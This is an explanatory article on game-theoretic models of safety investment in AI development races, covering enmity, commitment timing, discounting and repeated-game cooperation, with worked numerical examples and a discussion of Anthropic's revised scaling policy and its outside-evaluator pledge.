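# Safety investment in AI races: discounting, the timing of commitments, and when regulation helps

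## The basic race between speed and safety

An AI race is a competition in which several developers try to build the same powerful technology and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Safety work slows a developer down, because the staff, money and computing power it uses cannot also go into making the system more capable. An unsafe system may cause a disaster that ruins careful rivals along with its developer. Each developer therefore weighs its own chance at the reward against a risk that it bears only in part, and the result can be less safe than any of them would like.

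Employees of the companies involved describe the situation in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Two months later, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government telling them to.

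Researchers study such questions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. A developer's *safety level*, written s, is how much speed or money it gives up to lower the chance that its system causes a disaster. Its *best response* is the choice that leaves it best off, given what its rival does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every developer is playing a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The numbers that follow illustrate mechanisms and do not measure any real company.

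### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The formal literature on AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Later papers mostly cite the 2016 journal version. Economists had modelled patent races since the 1970s, but as Fudenberg and Koh point out, research in those models does not expose all the competitors to a common disaster.

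In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' safety levels have no effect on the outcome, since their systems never run.

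A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the intermediate example of e = 0.4, which means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

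Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, whatever the maximum capability µ. Skimping on safety therefore decides the race when µ is small, but it seldom changes who wins when µ is large, because the teams' capabilities then usually differ by much more than one point.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The assumption looks odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the AI research of their day, in which organisations knew what resources they had and did not know how hard AI was or which route led there. All teams are then in the same position, choose the same s and win with probability 1/n. Consider a team that trims its safety by a small amount ε:

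- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra victory brings s·e, and the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its system is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss cancel, which gives s = µ/(e·n), or s = 1 where that expression exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

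If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the equilibrium safety level is s = c/(e·n − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are more careful than weak ones because they expect to win without sacrificing safety. The winner can be reckless only if every team turns out weak.

If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on the capability gap between it and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − gap. Overtaking would earn it about s − gap, while staying behind earns it (1 − e)s. The leader can raise s until these payoffs are equal, at s = gap/e. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking.

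The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from these formulas, first for a baseline case and then with one quantity changed at a time.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability range doubled (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

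Risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought policy could do little to change µ, because the technology largely determines it. The one option they saw was to steer research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

There are more ways to reduce enmity. The 2013 report suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues used the model to analyse another method, the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this clause, every developer pledges to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge narrows the gap between winner and loser, which in the model has the same effect on behaviour as lower enmity. If the teams value the donated money as highly as their own profits, pledging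 half the prize is equivalent to cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5. The effect of hostility also depends on who is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when no team knows any team's capability, and also when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72%. At µ = 6, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%, because five teams are much less likely than two to all be weak. Adding teams helps only when capabilities vary widely and teams keep them secret, so this result is a weak general argument for having more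 competitors.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous, using a model without the capability draw in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

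### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is high, letting teams see each other's capabilities adds further danger, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow, openness can be safer than secrecy, as the third row of the table shows.

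This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that rule by letting luck play a part. A lead in performance raises the chance of victory by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one. They found that mutual knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, mutual knowledge is safer, because a close rival gains little by cutting corners, while teams that are far apart learn that they need not compete so hard. Total ignorance is still never worse than private knowledge.

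Another reason for caution about ignorance is that both models assume teams have correct beliefs about the range of possible capabilities, even if they may not know each other's, whereas real rivals can be badly wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the time the Americans learned of their mistake in 1961, they had built 40 missiles and the Soviets four, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. The same article offers the space race as an opposite case, in which the public launch of Sputnik led Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had given low priority. These cases illustrate the article's model but do not test it.

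### A race between two developers

The essential logic fits into a smaller example, which is this reference's own illustration and not a published model. Two developers, i and j, choose safety levels s_i and s_j between 0 and 1 at the same moment. Developer i wins with probability

p_i = 1/2 + s_j − s_i,

or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula runs past those limits. Equal safety makes the race a coin toss, and each hundredth of safety that a developer gives up adds one percentage point to its chance of winning. The winner's system is safe with probability s_i, in which case the winner gets 1. The loser gets 0, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Developer i's expected payoff is therefore

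u_i = p_i · s_i = (1/2 + s_j − s_i) · s_i.

A slightly higher s_i makes a victory more likely to be worth something, which matters in proportion to p_i. It also makes victory less likely, which costs s_i. Developer i does best where the two balance, at p_i = s_i, and solving for s_i gives the best response:

s_i = 1/4 + s_j/2.

Developer j faces the same problem. Each developer's choice is the best response to the other's only at s_i = s_j = 0.5, which is the Nash equilibrium. Each developer wins half the time, half of all victories end in disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety instead, each would still win half the time, but no victory would end in disaster. Each would then have an expected payoff of 0.5, which gives the highest possible combined payoff.

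Complete safety on both sides is unstable, because either developer can gain by lowering its own. If one drops to 0.75 while the other stays at 1, it raises its chance of winning to 75% and its payoff to 0.5625, while its rival's payoff falls to 0.25. If both keep adjusting to each other's last choice, their safety levels run 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on down towards 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium.

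Returning to complete safety alone does not help either. If one developer does so while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5, the careful one is certain to lose and the probability of disaster is still 50%. This explains much of the interest in rules that bind every developer at once.

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. The label fits exactly if the developers can choose only between safety levels of 1 and 0.75. It fits less well over the full range of choices, because the best safety level depends on the rival's, rising from 0.25 against a rival with no precautions to 0.75 against a completely safe one. Safety levels in the example are thus *strategic complements*, meaning that more safety by one developer makes the other want more. This happens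 because a more careful rival is slower, so the other developer is more likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. Other assumptions can make safety levels *strategic substitutes*, so that more safety by one developer makes the other want less.

The example agrees with the 2013 model for two teams that know nobody's capability, with e = 1 and µ = 1, where s = µ/(e·n) is also 0.5. Both cases are limited by assuming full enmity, where the loser gets nothing whether or not the winner's system is safe, so a disaster leaves the loser no worse off. All the damage that the developers do to each other therefore comes from the contest for the prize. With lower enmity, the loser would also benefit from the winner's success, and a reckless winner would destroy that benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats this as a separate force called the *hazard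 externality*, the part of the disaster risk from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. People outside the industry also bear some of that risk, and the developers' joint optimum does not count their losses.

### Timing and the weight of the future

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and the race then ends. Fudenberg and Koh class the model among games of "once-and-for-all decisions", and a footnote in the 2013 report mentions a dynamic process as a possible refinement. With only one round, teams cannot respond to their rivals' choices. All payoffs arrive together, so it makes no difference how patient anyone is. A developer also cannot raise its safety late in the race because its own systems have begun to alarm it.

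This leaves out the order in which developers move. A developer might make a *commitment*, a choice that it cannot later reverse and that rivals can see before they choose. The developer that commits is the *leader* and the one that responds is the *follower*, regardless of which has the more capable system. When developers move in sequence, they can make promises and threats, some of which are empty. In the two-developer example, a threat to abandon all precautions if a rival cuts corners is empty because a safety level of zero always yields a payoff of zero, so the developer would never want to carry it out. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such bluffs by requiring that every threat and promise would be carried out if the situation arose. For longer races, Fudenberg and Koh mostly use a narrower concept, the *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which choices also depend only on the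 current state of the race and not on how it got there.

The other question is how much a developer values future payoffs. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff received a period later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 that arrives in ten periods is worth about 0.35 now, and with δ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. A developer with a high δ is patient. Continuous-time models use a *discount rate* r, the rate at which future payoffs lose value, and for one period δ = exp(−r). In these models, the risk of disaster also accumulates over time through a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes, given that none has struck yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% a month produces a probability of catastrophe of about 11% over a year. A developer that slows down delays its profits but may face a lower hazard, and how it values that trade-off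 depends on δ.

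## What happens when one developer commits to safety first

In the two-developer example, each developer chose its safety level without seeing the other's, and both chose 0.5. Now suppose one developer leads by committing to a safety level s_L, and the other follows by choosing s_F after seeing s_L. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The payoffs are the same as before.

### Solving the race backwards

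The usual way to find the subgame-perfect equilibrium is backward induction, which starts from the last move. The follower will play its best response to whatever it sees, so s_F = 1/4 + s_L/2. The leader can work this out in advance and put it into its own payoff:

u_L = (1/2 + s_F − s_L) · s_L = (3/4 − s_L/2) · s_L.

When the developers choose at the same moment, each extra hundredth of safety lowers a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. For a leader, which commits first, the loss is only half a point, because the follower responds by raising its own safety by half a hundredth. With this smaller loss, the leader's payoff is highest at s_L = 0.75, and the follower responds with 0.625.

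| | Safety (leader, follower) | Leader's chance of winning | Payoffs (leader, follower) | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.25, 0.25 | 50% |
| Leader commits to 0.75 | 0.75, 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.281, 0.391 | 67% |
| Leader commits to 1 | 1, 0.75 | 25% | 0.25, 0.563 | 81% |

Both developers do better when one commits to safety first. The first to commit wins less often than it otherwise would, but its victories are much less likely to end in disaster. The other developer gains more, because it faces a slower rival and has given up less speed itself.

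In the last row, the leader commits to complete safety. Its payoff is 0.25, the same as in the simultaneous race, but the chance of a safe outcome rises to 81%. A leader that cares even a little about people outside the race would therefore choose a safety level somewhat above 0.75.

### Why each developer would rather wait

A leader does better than it would in a simultaneous race whenever its rival reacts to its choice. *Oligopoly Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Tokyo, gives this standard result for firms that choose how much to produce. But the leader may still do worse than the follower. Esther Gal-Or showed in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) that, with two identical players, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower does less when the leader does more. If the follower instead moves in the same direction as the leader, the follower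 earns more. Safety levels in the example move in the same direction, so each developer would like the other to go first.

Suppose each developer must decide in advance whether to set its safety level early or late. If both go early or both go late, they are back in the simultaneous race and get 0.25 each. If only one goes early, it gets 0.281 and the other gets 0.391. A developer therefore gains from going early only if the other waits. There are two equilibria in which one developer leads, and each developer prefers the one in which it follows. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, each going early with probability 2/11, and about two-thirds of the time neither leads.

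Hamilton and Slutsky gave the standard analysis of such decisions in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (1990), and several economists have tested their predictions in experiments. In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) had pairs of participants act as firms and choose a production quantity in one of two periods. A firm that committed in the first period did not know whether its rival was doing the same, while a firm that waited could see any early choice. The theory predicts that one firm will lead and the other follow, but this was extremely rare, and pairs often reached the outcome expected when both firms choose simultaneously. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) had firms announce and commit to a production period in advance. The theory predicts that both firms will then choose the first period, but a substantial proportion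 of participants chose the second. Santos-Pinto (2008) reviewed these experiments in *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets* and found that simultaneous outcomes were the most common and that behaviour varied widely.

None of these experiments involved safety. In markets of this kind, a firm usually produces less when its rival produces more, so the leader has an advantage, yet few participants chose to lead. There is even less reason to expect a developer to volunteer to commit first in a race where waiting is the better position.

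Commitments can also be partial. Romano and Yildirim (2005) studied players who can add to their early actions in a second period but cannot reverse them, much as a developer can add to its safety spending but cannot recover money already spent. Without discounting, the model has a continuum of equilibria. Some involve "partial leadership", in which both players act at the start and the partial follower commits to just enough to limit its loss from following. With even slight discounting, at most three outcomes remain: one player leads, the other leads, or both wait and then act together. Which one occurs depends partly on how heavily the players discount.

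### When one developer's safety replaces the other's

The benefits of leading in the example come from the race for first place. A second example, also invented for illustration, removes the race and treats safety as a shared good. Two developers pay for safety research that protects both of them, such as methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in any AI system. Their combined effort is S = s_1 + s_2, and developer i's payoff is

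u_i = S − S²/4 − s_i²/2.

The first two terms are the protection both developers receive, which grows more slowly as S rises. The last term is the developer's loss from its own effort. If developer i adds a little effort, it gains 1 − S/2 in protection and loses s_i per unit of effort added. When both developers choose at the same time, the gain and loss are equal at s_1 = s_2 = 1/2, so total safety is S = 1 and each developer gets 0.625. Their combined payoff would be highest if each chose 2/3.

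If developer 1 leads, the follower's best response is s_2 = (2 − s_1)/3. For each extra unit of effort by the leader, the follower cuts its own by a third of a unit, because it already benefits from the leader's effort. The leader can exploit this by doing less, since the follower will make up part of the difference. The leader's payoff is highest at s_1 = 4/11, and the follower then chooses s_2 = 6/11. Total safety falls from 1 to 10/11. The leader's payoff rises slightly, to 0.636, and the follower's drops to 0.554. Both developers would now rush to commit first, and if both succeeded they would be back at the simultaneous outcome.

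A well-meaning leader can still raise total safety in this setting. If it commits to 2/3, its share of the joint optimum, the follower drops to 4/9 and the total rises to 10/9. However, the leader's own payoff falls to 0.580, so a developer that cares only about its own payoff would not make that commitment.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms strategic complements and substitutes in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). Two players' actions are complements if an increase in one makes a further increase in the other more profitable, and substitutes if it makes it less profitable. The cross-derivative ∂²u_i/∂s_i∂s_j is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. It is +1 in the race example and −1/2 in the shared-good example. Each developer benefits from its rival's safety in both examples, so a leader always wants the follower to be safer. To achieve this, the leader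 chooses more safety than it would in a simultaneous game if the actions are complements, and less if they are substitutes.

Real developers face both situations, because they compete for customers and for first place but also benefit from one another's published safety research. A commitment to release systems more slowly mainly eases competitive pressure, which gives rivals reason to slow down too. A commitment to fund safety research that everyone can use may lead rivals to spend less on their own.

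*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post from a series on modelling AI governance, presents a numerical model of a race in which any player, including the loser, can cause a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is the product of all the players' individual chances. When one player has more to lose from a disaster, it becomes safer. The other player also becomes a little safer, because it doesn't need to put as many resources into competing. The model changes one player's preferences and doesn't include a commitment, but the result suggests that safety levels can remain complements when the risk is shared.

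### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes a different source of risk. Each of N players chooses how powerful to make its technology, and any technology that exceeds an unknown threshold of power destroys everyone. The chance of disaster therefore depends only on the most powerful technology. If there is no disaster, players with more powerful technologies are more likely to win the prize. A parameter α determines how much power matters. When α is low, power hardly affects who wins, and when α is very high, the player with the most powerful technology almost always wins.

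The least careful player sets the risk for everyone, so a player that is more careful makes nobody safer and only lowers its own chance of winning. It would therefore loosen its restrictions until it matched the least careful player. In every equilibrium without randomisation, all players choose the same level of caution, even if some fear disaster much more than others. The player that values the prize most determines which levels are possible.

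There are usually several such levels. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being careful alone. There may also be safer ones, where going further than the others would add more risk than it is worth. In an example where risk rises in proportion to power, Polborn derives the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium (provided that it lies below the risk at maximum recklessness):

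P = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) · (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

Here π is the value of the prize to the keenest player, relative to the loss from a disaster. If the prize is worth a tenth of that loss and there are two players, the formula gives a risk of about 7% when α = 3 and about 42% when α = 30.

Moving in turn helps here even if the first developer is not exceptionally careful. If the first developer chooses the level of the safest equilibrium, the second has no reason to choose a different one. Polborn notes that only the best of the simultaneous-move equilibria remains when developers move sequentially. In this model, committing first prevents a needlessly risky equilibrium, but it does not reduce risk below the level given by the formula.

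### Splitting resources between speed and safety

A year later Polborn co-authored *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms, above which firms race for AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. It is not the paper's own model, and it leaves out the date of arrival. Suppose n firms equally divide one unit of resources. Firm i spends x_i on speed and the rest, s_i = 1/n − x_i, on safety. Its probability of reaching AGI first equals its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, its system is safe with probability s_i. The winner gets 1 from a safe system and the others get 0, while every firm loses D in a disaster.

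Consider a firm that moves a small amount ε from safety to speed when all firms are spending alike:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²x). Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s to it, since the risk of disaster is the same either way.
- In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its system is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. It then loses the prize and also suffers the damage, a loss of 1 + D.

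The gain equals the loss when s = (1 + D)/(n(2 + D) − 1). The table uses D = 0.2, so a disaster causes each firm a loss equal to a fifth of the prize's value.

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 65% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 36% | 79% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 38% | 85% | −0.02 |
| 5 | 40% | 88% | −0.06 |

The critical number of firms lies between three and four. With four firms, even the winner expects a small loss, and all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race expects a larger loss, −0.17, because it shares the damage from a disaster and has no chance at the prize. Each firm therefore still prefers to win and keeps spending on speed.

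A commitment helps in this example too. Suppose one of two firms commits in advance to the amount of speed that suits it best. It cuts the share of its resources spent on speed from 29% to 23%, and its rival responds by cutting its own share to 27%. The chance of disaster falls from 64.7% to 62.7%. The leader's payoff rises from 0.047 to 0.051 and the follower's from 0.047 to 0.072, so following is again better than leading. The improvement in safety is much smaller than in the race between two developers, where the same kind of leadership cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%.

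According to UChicago Harris, the published result is that if one company can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The working paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, listing commitment devices among several policies that can improve welfare "in some environments", along with consolidation, limits on resources and cautious public entry into the race.

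The two papers Polborn worked on reach different conclusions about how the number of competitors affects risk. In the 2025 model, the risk is highest with two players, as long as no player values the prize more than it fears a disaster. With α = 3 and the same small prize as before, going from two players to five lowers the risk from about 7% to 4.5%. The results differ mainly because the models differ on whether a losing player's recklessness adds to the risk. In the simplified example, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm's unsafe system does harm only if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join. In Polborn's 2025 model, a player that is more reckless than everyone else raises the risk whether or not it wins. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, but a disaster is just as bad for the player that causes it.

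### What makes a commitment believable

A leader always has a reason to break its promise, so it gains from making one only if it cannot break it. Once the follower has settled on a safety level of 0.625, the leader's best response is 0.5625. If it could drop from 0.75 to that level unnoticed, its payoff would rise from 0.281 to 0.316. A follower that expects this will not choose 0.625, and both developers end up back at 0.5.

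Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of action, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. This works only if the other side knows that the bridge is gone and that nobody can quickly rebuild it.

Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed how much depends on the first of these conditions. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice with a small chance of error. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen 0.75, it will treat any other reading as a mistake and still choose 0.625. The leader can then cut its safety to 0.5625 without changing the follower's choice, so 0.75 cannot be an equilibrium. However small the chance of error, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one that arises when both developers choose at the same time.

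Later work softened this conclusion. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens found that such games also have an equilibrium in which players randomise to some extent, and that its outcome approaches the one the leader prefers as the observation error shrinks. Huck and Müller (2000) tested Bagwell's prediction in the laboratory and found no support for it among experienced players. A little noise probably does not destroy the value of leading, but a follower cannot respond to the leader's choice if it cannot tell at all whether the leader has kept its promise.

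A developer can commit to speed more easily than to restraint. If it builds a large data centre, it has spent money it cannot get back, and rivals can see the building. If it slows down, it keeps its staff and chips and can quickly return to full speed, and rivals cannot see much of its work. To make restraint believable, it would have to give someone else the power to stop it, or accept a penalty for breaking its promise.

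### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest recent test of a one-sided safety promise is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version is built around safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and disclosures called Risk Reports.

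Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going. *Who Can Say No* (2026), an essay on who controls the pace of AI development, says a company that stops while its rivals continue may fall years behind them without reducing the danger to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

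In the race between two developers, Kaplan's argument is correct if the rival does not react, because the chance of disaster stays at 50% when only one developer commits to complete safety. If the rival responds in its own interest, it raises its safety level to 0.75, the chance of disaster falls to 19%, and the careful developer is no worse off. Anthropic's decision therefore rests on a judgement that other companies would not have slowed down much in response.

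Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". One further criticism, suggested by the models, is that rivals never had strong grounds for treating the pledge as fixed, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself, and did. Rivals may have failed to respond because they doubted the pledge, in which case their lack of response is weak evidence of what a binding pledge would achieve.

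The other criticism is that, under the new condition, a company that will pause only when it has a significant lead is promising roughly what self-interest would lead it to do anyway. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team is safer the further ahead it is, even without a promise. Such a promise gives a close rival little reason to slow down, and in the model the danger is greatest when the race is close.

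### The pledge to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for three steps: evaluators from outside organisations working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

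This looks like a leader and a follower moving in the same direction, as expected if their safety choices are strategic complements, but it is weak evidence for the theory because both companies were reacting to the same events. Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI might well have accepted evaluators without Anthropic's example.

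The two companies also matched each other on openness, which is different from matching on safety. Hosting evaluators does not oblige a developer to slow down, so if rivals fail to follow, the developer loses much less than it would by pausing. For that reason, *Who Can Say No* recommends that a laboratory start with a similar step, publishing a record of its decisions and the names of those who hold power over them, without revealing what its systems can do or agreeing to slow down. The first laboratory to do this would face some administrative costs and public scrutiny but little competitive disadvantage.

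Evaluators could still make later promises to slow down more believable by letting rivals observe and respond to what a company actually does, as Bagwell's argument requires. This depends on whether evaluators can tell outsiders that a company has broken its safety commitments, because rivals learn little from findings that stay inside the company. It also matters whether a company can dismiss its evaluators, since a developer planning to break a promise would want to do that first.

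Amodei writes that the perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. In response, *Who Can Say No* cites the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each side could check what the other was doing, and neither had to go first.

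## Why patience can raise safety or lower it

A developer keeps a promise to hold back only if the later losses from breaking it outweigh the immediate gain. More patient developers have a higher discount factor δ, so they give those losses more weight. Patience therefore often makes developers safer, but it also makes a distant prize more worth racing for. Discounting affects safety through four channels: fear of retaliation, the value of surviving, the value of a later prize and the losses from delay. The worked examples below are this report's own unless a source is named.

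### Fear of retaliation

Suppose the two developers from the first example race again with each new generation of models. The payoffs in each generation are the same as before, and in a disaster the developers lose only that generation's payoff. After each generation, each developer sees what the other did. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they choose complete safety until either one lapses, then switch permanently to the one-round equilibrium of 0.5.

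The best lapse is again to 0.75, which raises a developer's payoff from 0.5 to 0.5625 for one generation. The punishment then holds that payoff at 0.25 in every later generation. The developer gains 0.0625 now, and its later losses of 0.25 per generation are worth 0.25 · δ/(1 − δ) today. The losses are at least as large as the gain when δ ≥ 0.2, so even a developer that values the next generation's payoff at a fifth of today's would stay safe. The threat is credible because 0.5 is each developer's best response to 0.5.

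The same reasoning works for any repeated game of this kind. Let C be a player's payoff per round when everyone cooperates, D its best one-round payoff from breaking ranks, and N its payoff in the one-round Nash equilibrium. Cooperation can last if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In the example this is 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2. The argument goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates Friedman's result that any outcome every player prefers to a one-round equilibrium can last if players discount the future little enough.

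Developers with a δ below 0.2 can still keep safety above 0.5. The highest level they can both sustain is 1/2 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which is about 0.72 at δ = 0.1. Temporary punishment can also be enough to deter a lapse. If δ is at least 0.25, one generation of ordinary racing followed by a return to complete safety is sufficient.

Patience makes safety possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure against a rival trying to hurt it. In the example, a developer can secure a payoff of only 0.0625, because the rival can abandon all precautions. Two very patient developers could therefore also get stuck, both at a safety level of 0.13 with an 87% chance of disaster in each generation, if each expected the other to punish any change.

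Laboratory evidence supports this mechanism. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had anonymous pairs play prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether they played another. The chance of another round takes the place of δ. Participants cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4. Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs at a chance of 1/2. By the formula above, the threshold is 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in under 3% of outcomes with the first set and almost 19% with the second. The threshold mattered, but most outcomes fell short of mutual cooperation even above it.

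Retaliation also requires a rival that can retaliate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models an AI race between two states in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. A breach by either side sets off a race. In one example, even with a high δ of 0.95, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer has much to fear from a race.

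### Having more to lose

Now suppose that a disaster ends the race for good. To isolate this effect, rule out retaliation by letting each developer's choice depend only on whether the race is still running. Let V be the value to a developer of entering a new generation. With p_i and p_j as the chances of winning, developer i's payoff is

u_i = p_i · s_i + δV · (p_i · s_i + p_j · s_j).

The bracket is the chance that the generation passes without a disaster, whoever wins it. A careless victory now puts all later generations at risk as well as the current prize. When both developers choose alike, the equilibrium satisfies

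s = 1/2 + δV/2, with V = (s/2)/(1 − δs).

| Discount factor δ | Safety level | Chance of disaster in each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2/3 | 0.75 or 1 | 25% or 0% |
| Above about 0.69 | 1 | 0% |

Two equilibria exist at δ = 2/3 because safety and the value of the future, V, depend on each other. If the developers expect complete safety from now on, V is 1.5, which is just enough to make complete safety worthwhile today. If they expect a safety level of 0.75, V is only 0.75, and they choose a safety level of 0.75 today.

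Moderately patient developers (δ = 0.5) are noticeably more careful than they would be in a single round, but they still have only about an 8% chance of getting through five generations without a disaster.

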